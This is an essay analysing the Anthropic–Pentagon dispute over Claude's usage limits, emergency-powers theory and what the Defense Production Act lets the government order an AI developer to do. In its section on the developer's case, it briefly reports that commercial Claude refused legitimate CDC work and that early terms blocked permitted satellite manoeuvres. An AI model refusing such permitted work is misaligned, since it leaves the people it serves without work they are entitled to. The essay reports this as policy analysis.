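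Conscience is a good reason to refuse to take part in something, but a weaker reason to control what other people do. A doctor may refuse to assist at an execution, but this does not give her the right to stop it. Anthropic's employees may refuse to build an autonomous weapon, and the company may refuse to sell Claude for one, but their conscience gives them much less of a claim over what soldiers do with a model the military already has. If the Pentagon has agreed to a condition, it should keep to it because it promised, and Anthropic's values have little to do with that.

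Soldiers' consciences also matter because a government usually needs many people to carry out an order, and some of them may refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. According to thezvi, Amodei has argued for keeping humans involved partly in the hope that a person would refuse or report an illegal order. AI systems that obeyed every order would remove this check, and a leader with enough of them would need far fewer people to cooperate.

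Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) treats Anthropic's demand for a human in the "kill chain" (the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike) as a partial answer to the threat.

This is a serious objection to autonomous weapons that attack people, and to software that lets a few officials watch a whole population. It hardly applies to missile defence, because nobody wants an interceptor crew to refuse to save a city, and interceptors are of little use to a leader who wants to arrest his opponents.

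The worry about concentrated power also counts against developers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic vs Hegseth* points out that AI companies spent years comparing their technology to nuclear weapons, and that the US government now uses the comparison to argue that a private company should not control the technology. Michael made this argument on the podcast, adding that Claude has its own constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have, and that this is "not the U.S. constitution". In November 2026, a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's warnings about advanced AI when it urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

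They have a point that if AI systems are becoming that powerful, it is dangerous to let a chief executive decide what those systems may be used for. But it is also dangerous to let an administration use them without outside limits. The companies' warnings are a better argument for control by Congress and the courts than for trusting either Anthropic or the Pentagon.

### Permitting a class of uses

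Michael was right that nobody can list every emergency in advance, but a contract can instead describe a class of uses by its features. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does this when it exempts some defences against fast attacks from senior review. A hypothetical carve-out could permit any use of the model to detect, track, intercept or avoid an incoming missile, drone or other uncrewed weapon. The table applies this clause to several cases, including some that Michael has raised.

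| Use | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a hypersonic missile | Yes | It is an incoming uncrewed weapon |
| Shooting down drones over a base with a laser | Yes | So is each drone |
| Moving a satellite out of a missile's path | Yes | The clause includes avoiding a weapon |
| Firing at an approaching aircraft with a crew | No | There are people in the target |
| Destroying a launcher that is about to fire | Unclear | It would prevent the attack, but the missile is not yet incoming and the strike could kill people |
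| Disrupting a missile's guidance by cyberattack | Unclear | It may stop the missile without intercepting it in the usual sense |
| Searching Americans' location records for someone guiding the drones | No | The search is for a person |

The clause would cover missiles from any country, including types not yet invented, without having to list them. The Pentagon's best reply is that some cases are unclear. Destroying a launcher may be the only way to stop a missile that is too fast to intercept, and that decision could be just as urgent as an interception. Negotiators could add launchers to the clause, but they would then have to consider command posts and the radars that guide the missiles. Each addition would bring the carve-out closer to covering ordinary warfare.

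Negotiators can settle some of these cases by agreeing who decides when the contract's wording is unclear. The contract could let a commander act on any reasonable reading during an attack and explain the decision afterwards. The commander would not have to call Anthropic first, and the restriction would still apply as usual at other times. The Pentagon would have to accept that others might later question the commander's reading, but military lawyers and Congress can already do that.

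Michael's 20 years are also less of a problem than they seem. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was for two years, so they could have revised the terms at renewal. He might answer that military equipment lasts much longer than contracts. He said on the podcast that some American military planes are 40 years old and the country's nuclear missiles are 50. It could be difficult to remove a model from a weapon built around it. That is a good reason to settle the terms before building the weapon, or to buy lasting rights to the model.

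His complaint was strongest in August 2025. By his account, Anthropic's terms at the time barred the Pentagon from using Claude to plan a strike or move a satellite, and no military could work easily under such limits. But Anthropic agreed during the talks to remove most of its restrictions, so the argument about unpredictable uses then applied to only the two that remained. In November 2026 Michael was still telling CNBC that the company forbade battlefield management and weapons development, as Freedom Bunker reported. This does not match the court's account of Anthropic's demands by the end of the talks. He may have meant earlier terms, or the stricter ones for commercial customers.

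### From missile defence to domestic surveillance

Even if the points about time, companies and unpredictability are all true, they support only letting the government use AI against unforeseen attacks. But the conclusion covers every lawful use, and most of those are never urgent.

One way to see the gap is to compare expected harms for a given type of use. Let *p* be the chance that a restriction blocks something the country urgently needs, and *H* the resulting harm. Let *q* be the chance that the government will misuse the system without the restriction, and *M* the resulting harm. On this simple test, the restriction should be lifted if *p* × *H* is greater than *q* × *M*.

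Nobody knows these numbers, but the comparison has to be made separately for each type of use. In missile defence, *H* could be the loss of a city, and a government could gain little by misusing an interceptor, so the case for permitting missile defence is strong. But that value of *H* does not apply to domestic surveillance, where a restriction would block something quite different and the possible misuse is much worse.

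To extend the argument to domestic surveillance, its defenders would have to show that some attacks can be stopped only by searching the records of millions of Americans, that officials could not get permission in time, and that the danger of such attacks outweighs the harm of having such a system in place all year.

The most persuasive version of this argument is that officials can't search records they haven't collected, so they must collect everyone's before they know whose they will need. The US government made a similar argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and for years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in 2014 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome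 of a counterterrorism investigation.

The programme also shows how much can depend on who decides what is lawful. A court that meets in secret approved it repeatedly from 2006, but in May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that it went beyond what Congress had authorised. A developer with an "any lawful use" contract would have had no grounds to object during those nine years, and might not even have known about the programme until Edward Snowden leaked documents about it in 2013.

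Michael answered on the podcast that the Pentagon is not the FBI and that spying on Americans is not its job. He also said that Anthropic's proposed wording on bulk collection was so broad that looking up one person's LinkedIn profile would have broken the contract. If so, the wording was badly drafted, and he said the two sides began rewriting it. Negotiators could write a contract that distinguishes looking up one profile from combining the records of millions of people, for example based on how many people a search covers and whether officials have a reason to suspect them.

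Within days of Anthropic's deadline, the Pentagon gave up some authority over lawful uses by accepting a limit on domestic surveillance in its contract with OpenAI. That makes it hard to argue that missile defence requires authority over every lawful use.

The official who talked about tactical operations also told Albergotti that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used". If that is right, the Pentagon was relying on a broader principle, that only the law may limit how the military uses technology. The missile example makes this principle more vivid but gives little extra reason to believe it, because the principle applies just as well to peacetime office work, and someone who rejects it can still permit missile defence.

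### The ticking bomb

A similar argument appears in the debate about torture. In a hypothetical case, the police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and will not say where it is. Many people feel that torture must be allowed if it is the only way to find the bomb in time, and some conclude that the law should permit torture in emergencies.

The philosopher Henry Shue discussed a case like this in *Torture* (1978). He conceded that torture might be permissible in exactly those circumstances, but warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics" and argued that torture should remain illegal. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he explained that the case is artificial because people who use it add conveniences that reality seldom provides. The police have the right man, he tells the truth quickly, and they never need to torture anyone again. People also leave out the training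 and organisation that competent torturers would need, which a government would have to set up long before the bomb was found.

Israel's experience supports Shue's concern about general rules. In 1987 an official commission used the ticking-bomb scenario to help justify "moderate" physical pressure during interrogations. In 1998 B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, estimated that the security service was using methods amounting to torture on about 85% of the Palestinians it interrogated. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the service had no general authority to use such methods, although an interrogator who faced a real ticking bomb might have a defence if prosecuted.

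The missile question has some of the same weaknesses. It assumes that Claude could help stop the missile and that the military has no other way to do it, but Aegis and Patriot already intercept missiles without a language model. More importantly, it leaves out the preparation. Nobody can connect a model to an interceptor in 90 seconds. Engineers would have to build the connection, and the Pentagon would have to test it and train people to use it, which would take months or years. Lawyers for both sides could use that time to settle whether the contract allowed it, so if Claude were ready to help when the missile appeared, the question of permission should have been resolved long before.

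The comparison fails in one important way, because torture is a terrible thing to do to a person even if it saves a city, while intercepting a missile is not wrong in itself. There are good reasons to fear that torture will spread once a government permits it, but no similar reason to fear the spread of missile interception, so a government can permit interception openly and in advance. Armed forces also face and prepare for missile attacks, so Michael's example is less artificial than that of the perfectly informed interrogator.

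Missile defence is not wrong in the first place, so a carve-out for it is easy to accept, but this also weakens the argument for authority over every lawful use. People who defend torture try to show that an emergency can justify an act that is normally wrong. The missile example includes no such act, so it gives no reason to think that an emergency would justify mass surveillance or a weapon that chooses which people to kill, the uses that worried Anthropic.

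### Testing the developer's case

Amodei's argument has a similar structure. AI makes some harmful things possible that the law does not yet forbid, and developers may notice this before legislators do. Amodei concludes that a developer should keep some limits of its own until the law catches up.

Amodei also relies on an extreme case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted his January 2026 essay as calling for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anyone who distrusts the missile example should be equally careful with this one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) admits that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. Like Michael, he is asking for rules now because of a future he cannot predict.

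Amodei's claim that the law lags behind technology is plausible for data that agencies buy, but Congress has considered the subject. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the bill died in the Senate. He could call this another example of the law failing to keep up. But it could also mean that elected legislators did not agree on a ban, and a company has no special right to decide the matter for them.

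Developers make mistakes too. Commercial Claude refused legitimate work at the CDC, and if Michael's account is right, Anthropic's early terms stopped the military from using Claude to move a satellite. People who object to a government decision can vote, complain to Congress or sometimes sue, but they have fewer options when they object to a company's usage restriction.

Anthropic's case is still stronger than the Pentagon's in one respect, because Anthropic asks for much less. If its two restrictions were a mistake, the Pentagon would lose one company's model for two kinds of work, whereas mistakenly granting authority over every lawful use could do much wider harm, which secrecy might hide from the public. This advantage depends on the Pentagon having other suppliers, and it had hardly any on classified networks in early 2026.

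Other suppliers also limit what Anthropic's restrictions can achieve. Michael said on the podcast that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to all lawful uses of its model Grok on classified and unclassified networks. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter recognised this problem. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies and wrote that its strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

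If every leading developer refused the same uses, the restrictions would be much more effective, but also much harder to defend as one company's choice about its own business. A few companies would have decided what the armed forces could do with the best AI systems, and Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would be far stronger than it was against Anthropic alone.

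## How emergency powers are kept out of ordinary times

A missile attack may justify powers that a government should not have in ordinary times, such as the power to override a supplier's contract. Constitutional lawyers have long argued about how to grant such powers without making them permanent. Much of the recent American debate followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and concerned the detention of suspects, but most of it applies equally to orders about AI systems.

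### What counts as an emergency

Canada's Emergencies Act has one of the clearer definitions of an emergency. It describes a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians or their country's security, and that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the government had not met this test when it used the Act against truckers' protests in 2022, partly because the police had cleared blockades elsewhere with their ordinary powers.

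Somebody also has to decide when an emergency is over. According to *Holmes on Emergencies*, Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Supreme Court justice of the early twentieth century, considered this a question of fact. On that view, an emergency does not continue just because an official says so.

A missile in flight meets the Canadian test if the existing contract and laws do not let the military respond. China's possession of such missiles is a serious threat but does not meet the test. It will still exist next year, so a government has time to pass laws and renegotiate contracts.

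War is also a separate category, since it can last for years and includes a lot of routine work, such as paying soldiers. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, points out in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that a war between states usually has a visible end, such as a surrender or treaty. A campaign against terrorists has no such ending, so wartime powers used against them could last indefinitely.

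Hegseth gave the instruction to buy AI as though the country were at war because he wanted purchases to move faster. He may have been right that the Pentagon buys too slowly, but he allowed 180 days for changing the contracts, which was long enough to ask Congress for a new law.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman would let the executive act alone at first, then make its powers steadily harder to keep. After a major terrorist attack, the president could declare an emergency. It would lapse unless a majority of the legislature approved it within a week, or within two weeks at most if the legislature was not in session. That approval would last two or three months. Extending it for two more months would require 60% of the votes, the next two months 70%, and every later renewal 80%. With an 80% threshold, 21 of the 100 US senators could end the emergency by voting against renewal.

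Under Ackerman's proposal, opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, and the government would have to show those committees all its documents. Ackerman would also allow emergency powers only after an actual attack. Security services always report serious threats, he argues, so a president who had to show only a "clear and present danger" could nearly always find a secret report to cite.

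Ackerman himself raises the main objection, which is that officials who have emergency powers available may use them for middling crises that ordinary law could handle ("If you build it, they will come"). In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) were suspicious of this kind of proposal, which they called "talk of leaving the Constitution behind".

He replies that the existing alternative, relying on judges to correct abuses, is too slow. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime measures against Japanese Americans, and Congress did not compensate the survivors until 1988. If attacks come every few years, the next one will arrive before the courts have recovered from the last.

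South Africa already has a simpler version, which requires 60% of the National Assembly to approve later renewals. Ackerman concedes that this is a weak check in a country where one party had won almost two-thirds of the seats. It would be stronger in the United States, where a party seldom holds 60% of either house, so it would usually need some of its opponents' votes.

### Gross's open lawbreaking

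Oren Gross takes almost the opposite approach in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He would leave the law as it is and accept that officials may sometimes have to break it to prevent a catastrophe. They must then admit what they did and explain why. The public decides, through the legislature, the courts or an election, whether to approve their actions or punish them.

Gross worries that if judges stretch the law to permit an emergency measure, their ruling will remain as a precedent that later governments can use in calmer times. An official who openly breaks the law leaves no such precedent.

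Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861. He suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, without first asking Congress. He then defended himself to Congress by asking whether all the laws but one should "go unexecuted" to avoid violating that one. In 1863, Congress passed a law authorising suspensions.

Ackerman objects that lawlessness "may escalate uncontrollably" once officials treat it as a virtue, because they can stir up more panic to justify continuing. Gross answers that officials cannot know in advance whether the public will approve. Gross argues that this uncertainty makes acting outside the law riskier for them, so they should do it only when they are convinced they must.

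This deterrent depends on the public finding out, so it would work better against mass arrests than against a classified use of an AI system.

### Posner and Vermeule's case for deference

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislators should mostly leave emergencies to the executive. As *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarises their argument, the president is on average more competent than judges or legislators on national security and can act faster. Presidents make mistakes, but there is little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve on their decisions.

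A president who decides whether there is an emergency can give himself new powers by declaring one. The Dispatch criticised judges for allowing something like this in 2025, when President Trump relied on a law that applies only during an invasion or a rebellion, or when he cannot enforce the law with "the regular forces". A district court found that none of these conditions existed, but an appeals court deferred to Trump's assessment of the last one. The Dispatch argued that deciding whether the facts fit the words of a statute is a normal part of a judge's job.

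Vermeule (2008) accepts that presidents usually gain power in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would choose to give them, since some increase may be sensible after an attack. The answer probably changes with time. In the first hour, the president has far better information than anyone in Congress or the courts. A month later, legislators can hold hearings and judges can read the evidence, so there is much less reason to defer to the president.

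### Dyzenhaus's demand for legality

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that a government must act under law even in an emergency. He warns against "legal black holes", where no law restrains officials, and "grey holes", where legal procedures exist but are too weak to restrain them. He thinks grey holes are worse in one way, because they make an unrestrained government look lawful.

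He wants all parts of the state to help keep emergency action lawful. Legislators should write the powers down and provide for review, officials should give reasons for using them, and judges should check those reasons. The powers can be broad as long as someone independent can test how officials use them.

Sceptics doubt that judges can do this when the evidence is secret and a mistake could kill thousands of people. If judges approve nearly everything, Dyzenhaus's system becomes the grey hole he warned about. Vermeule has argued that such holes are unavoidable, because no legislature can write detailed rules for every crisis.

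Dyzenhaus answers that better institutions can help. In Britain, for example, a special commission hears immigration cases that involve national security. Its judges can see secret evidence, and a security-cleared lawyer can challenge that evidence on behalf of the person concerned.

A British case from December 2004 shows that judges can reject an emergency measure even when they defer to the government on whether there is an emergency. After the 2001 attacks, Britain had begun detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial. All but one of the nine judges accepted or were willing to assume that there was an emergency. But eight of the nine ruled against the detentions, largely because the government had not detained British suspects who seemed just as dangerous.

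### One order under the four models

Suppose a developer hosts the Pentagon's model and runs a filter that blocks all weapons work. The Pentagon has already connected the model to its missile defences and tested it. Radar then detects incoming missiles, and someone orders the developer to lift the filter so the model can help intercept them. None of these writers discussed this case, but their models of emergency powers suggest different rules for it.

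| Model | Who issues the order? | When does it lapse? | Who reviews it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | The president, under a statute passed beforehand | After a week if Congress is in session, unless a majority renews it | Congress, with help from a committee led by the opposition |
| Gross | Any official willing to take responsibility for breaking the law | It has no legal force, so each further use needs its own justification | The public, Congress and the courts, after a public admission |
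| Posner and Vermeule | The president | When the president decides that the danger has passed | Courts, very lightly, and voters |
| Dyzenhaus | An official named in a statute | When the conditions in the statute no longer apply, such as at the end of the alert | A court or tribunal that can see the secret evidence |

Ackerman's model fits this case least well. He designed it for the aftermath of a terrorist attack that had killed many people, so it would not strictly cover a missile still in the air. He also thought different kinds of emergency need different rules.

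All four models would let the military defend itself against a missile attack without waiting for a vote or a court hearing, so the need for speed does little to favour one model over another. They differ mainly in what happens after the alert ends.

On 13 January 2018, the authorities in Hawaii mistakenly warned of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct the alert. An order to turn off the filter only while that alert was in force would have ended with the correction. Under a one-week limit, the filter could have stayed off for days, and under presidential discretion, it could have stayed off until the president chose to restore it.

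For missile defence, a rule like Dyzenhaus's seems best. The government can foresee a missile attack, so legislators have time to define the permitted use and the event that ends it. Gross's model would work badly because an officer who must risk prosecution to save a city may hesitate. Ackerman's votes would become useful if officials wanted to keep the filter off for months after the attack.

### The ratchet argument

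These safeguards matter most if emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that they do. In a crisis, people demand action and the government takes on new powers. It gives up only some of them afterwards, so it ends up larger than it would have been without the crisis. Officials and businesses that benefit from the new arrangements defend them, courts leave precedents, and the public gets used to a bigger government. Economists and lawyers call this a ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction.

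Some American emergency measures have outlasted the emergencies that prompted them. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks during a financial crisis. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950 over the Korean War, and Ackerman notes that the Kennedy administration later relied on that declaration for an unrelated embargo against Cuba.

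Posner and Vermeule question what would make emergency powers persist, since legislators who grant a power during a crisis can usually repeal it later. They also question whether a lasting change is necessarily bad. A government that strengthens airport security after a hijacking and keeps the new measures may have learned something useful.

Some history suggests that emergency powers can be kept out of ordinary times. Congress passed a law in 1950 that let the government detain suspected spies and saboteurs during an emergency, but repealed it in 1971. The Roman Republic appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, each for no more than six months, and Ackerman writes that none of them broke the limit. The officials who appointed a dictator could not choose themselves.

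The ratchet is therefore a tendency with many exceptions. The Roman example also suggests that the design of a power affects how long it lasts. American emergency law has had an expiry rule since 1976, but it has worked much less well.

### The National Emergencies Act

In the 1970s a Senate committee found that four national emergencies, declared between 1933 and 1971, were still in effect. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president can still declare an emergency alone, but must specify which statutory powers he intends to use, publish the declaration and report to Congress. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

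Congress did not define an emergency in the National Emergencies Act. The House rejected an amendment that would have required Congress to approve any emergency lasting more than 30 days. Instead, the Act requires both houses to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but Ackerman found that neither had done so by 2004.

Congress also lost its best means of ending an emergency. The original Act let majorities in both houses end one without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, and Congress amended the Act two years later. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override the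 veto. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, with President Biden's signature.

The number of national emergencies in force grew from 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019) to 38 two years later (Federation of American Scientists, 2021) and around 40 when Trump returned to office in January 2025 (Little, 2025). He then declared new ones faster than any previous president (Lonsdorf, 2025), so the total has probably risen since.

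Many of these emergencies have lasted for decades. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, dated June 2026, lists 33 declarations from November 1979 to 14 September 2001. Nine were still in force after more than 24 years. The oldest is President Carter's declaration during the Iran hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency.

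The other 24 declarations had ended, which seems to support the critics of the ratchet argument, although presidents replaced some of them with new declarations on the same subject. Between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared six emergencies just to continue existing export controls, because Congress repeatedly failed to renew the ordinary law behind those controls on time.

Annual renewal has also become a formality. The Brennan Center notes that a 1995 emergency declaration about Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal was late. The government then continued it as though it had not lapsed.

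Most of these emergencies allow financial sanctions against foreign governments, companies and individuals. Few Americans notice them, and they are much less alarming than mass detention would be, but they are good evidence that an expiry date does little to limit an emergency power if its holder can renew it alone. If an order lifting a developer's limits worked the same way, presidents could keep renewing it for decades after the missile alert.

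### The tariff ruling of 2026

Most modern US emergencies rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Under it, a president can declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad and then block transactions and "regulate" imports, among other things. In 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. He declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits, which he described as "large and persistent". A persistent problem is hard to fit within Canada's definition of an emergency, which requires the situation to be temporary.

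Trump then changed the tariffs at will. He raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, then to 125% the next day. The government argued that courts could not review his declaration of an emergency.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three on 20 February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorise tariffs. The ruling rests mainly on the Act's wording. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and a tariff is a tax on imports. When Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it normally uses words such as "duty" and limits their size or duration. The Act does neither. It uses the word "regulate", and the government could not name any other statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax.

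Chief Justice John Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined. He relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly when it hands over a power of great economic or political importance. The government argued that emergency statutes should be exempt because Congress meant them to be flexible. Roberts rejected that exception, quoting a warning from the steel seizure case of 1952 that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the Act was enough to decide the case. Because Roberts's stricter approach to emergency statutes did not have a majority, lower courts do not have to follow it.

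The dissenting justices found it odd that the Act lets a president ban all imports from a country but not take the "far more modest step" of taxing them, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*. The majority replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money for the government.

The Supreme Court considered what powers the emergency declaration gave the president, but did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits were real emergencies. This approach is closer to Dyzenhaus's view than to Posner and Vermeule's, although judges who never question whether there is an emergency leave the president a lot of discretion.

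An order about an AI system would raise a different question, because it would not be a tax. Roberts accepted that the president has some independent power over foreign affairs, and that Congress may want to give him wide flexibility on national security. A court might therefore read a defence statute more generously than it read this one. But the government would still have to show that a statute or the Constitution authorizes the order, since declaring an emergency only makes existing powers available.

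## What US law lets the government order a developer to do

The government would most likely base an order to an AI developer on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. Congress passed the act early in the Korean War so that the president could direct industry towards military needs, but the president can use its main powers of command without declaring an emergency.

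### Priority orders and allocation

Title I of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president control suppliers in two ways. A priority order puts a defence contract ahead of a company's other work, and the president can require any company he finds "capable" of the work to accept it. An allocation order controls who receives materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991, which matters here because developers usually sell AI as a service.

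For either kind of order, the president only has to judge it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he also finds that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without causing appreciable hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market. An order about the Pentagon's own use of Claude would not need them.

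The president has delegated most of this work to the Commerce Department, which lets the Pentagon and other agencies place "rated" orders directly with companies. A supplier must fill rated orders before unrated ones if it cannot deliver everything on time. The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes technical information, processes and services among the items an agency can order.

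Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software. The allocation power is much less tested. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but has hardly used it since. Rozenshtein takes this history from James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

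A court can fine anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order up to $10,000, imprison them for up to a year, or do both (50 U.S.C. § 4513). The fine is small for a large AI company, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would be in contempt.

President Biden had already applied the Act to AI. His 2023 order used a different part of it, on gathering information, to make developers report on their training and safety tests. Trump later rescinded the order. It is a precedent for treating AI as a matter of national defence, but Biden did not use the Act to make anyone supply a model.

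### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that a November 2025 law moved the expiry date from 30 September 2025 to 30 January 2026, so most of the Act had apparently lapsed for several weeks that autumn. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending measure, whose text appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date again to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the measure became law on 2 September.

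The Act was therefore still in force in late November 2026, but was due to expire within weeks. Trump had invoked it as recently as October to spend $150 million on increasing fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The new limit might be easy to satisfy because dozens of national emergencies are already in force, though the president would have to use Title I to address one of them.

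The bill would also limit the president's control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that the extension was essential (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The limit would not apply to an order for the Pentagon's own supply of a model.

### An order to serve the Pentagon first

The mildest order would require Anthropic to supply its existing model to the Pentagon on the usual terms, but ahead of other customers. If a data centre could answer 1,000 requests a second and customers were sending 1,500, the Pentagon's requests would be answered first.

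A rated order for a model that Anthropic already sells is almost certainly lawful, because the regulation covers services and agencies have long bought software this way. The order could also reach Anthropic's suppliers, because a company that receives a rated order must place rated orders for whatever it needs to fill it. Claude Gov runs on other companies' computers, so priority might matter more to them than to Anthropic.

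A developer's best legal objection would be to the details of a particular order. A company must reject a rated order if it cannot meet the delivery date, and must then offer the earliest date on which it can deliver. This rule would apply to a Pentagon order for a model that Anthropic had not finished training.

A priority-rated order would not have settled the dispute, because Anthropic could have filled one while keeping both usage restrictions in the contract. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) forbids suppliers from imposing different terms on rated orders than on comparable unrated ones. Anthropic could easily have met that requirement, since its terms for the public were stricter than those for Claude Gov.

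### An order to supply the model without its restrictions

Hegseth's demand was probably closer to a second kind of order, under which Anthropic would supply the same model without the two usage restrictions.

The government's best argument is that removing the restrictions on Claude Gov would change only the contract, not the product. Claude would have the same parameters and abilities, and Anthropic would not need to alter any software because no technical measures enforced the restrictions. The president could then rely on his power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

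The government could find some support in an exception in the Act. Officials may not use Title I to make a private company help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president, or a cabinet-level official he has chosen, authorises it. Congress evidently thought some companies should have extra protection from taking part in some kinds of warfare, but it gave no such protection for autonomous weapons or surveillance. Even for chemical and biological warfare, it required senior approval instead of banning compulsion.

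Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells. It does not offer Claude to anyone without them, so the Pentagon would be ordering something new. The regulation lets a supplier reject a rated order if the customer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale", or if the order is for a service the supplier does not perform. A supplier must treat its customers alike when it relies on these grounds, and the Commerce Department can override them.

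Anthropic could also question whether the allocation power covers contract terms. The regulation defines allocation as controlling the distribution of materials, services or facilities. Rationing copper, for example, determines who gets it and how much. An order to drop a usage restriction would give the Pentagon wider permission to use the same amount of Claude, which is quite different from controlling distribution. The government could point back to the word "conditions" in the statute, but a court might take that to mean the conditions of the rationing.

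Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power "arguably tilts" this question towards the government. He also cites Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side is certain to win. Bullock seems right. The government has the stronger argument about whether the product changes, but it has used the allocation power so little since the 1950s that the power's outer limits are mostly unknown.

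### An order to retrain the model

The most demanding order would require Anthropic to train a new version of Claude that no longer refused the uses the Pentagon wanted. Its legality would depend on whether the government can make a company produce something it does not already make.

The government can argue that the Act's definitions cover retraining a model. The statute lets the president require work from any company he finds capable of it, and Anthropic is capable of training a model. The U.S. Code defines services to include any effort needed for "the development" of a critical technology item. An earlier edition of the Code defines critical technology to include any technology the president designates as essential to national defence. On this reading, the president could designate language models as a critical technology, describe Claude as an item that uses it, and order retraining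 as a service.

Officials could argue that adapting Claude for government work is a service Anthropic performs, because the company had already trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial version might refuse.

But a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a new contract does. Anthropic has never made a version for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The definition of services also doesn't settle whether the president can demand services that a company has never offered, because it only describes what counts as a service.

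Some federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have taken the broad view that they can order products a company does not ordinarily make. Baker objects that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Rozenshtein compares Baker's objection to the major questions doctrine, which requires clear wording from Congress and which Chief Justice Roberts applied to the tariffs.

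The doctrine helps Anthropic only moderately. Congress clearly meant the Act to let presidents command industry, so an order to one company may not seem like a surprising new power. The doctrine also lacked a majority in the tariff case, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh had written in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it to national security. But if presidents can order any capable company to redesign any product, as the government's theory implies, they could direct much of the software industry without a new law. A court might hesitate to read such broad power into wording from 1950.

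Priority orders do not cover employment contracts, so the government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude but could not use such an order to stop its engineers from resigning. If enough of the people who knew how to do the work left, the company might be unable to perform the contract.

#### Whether training is speech

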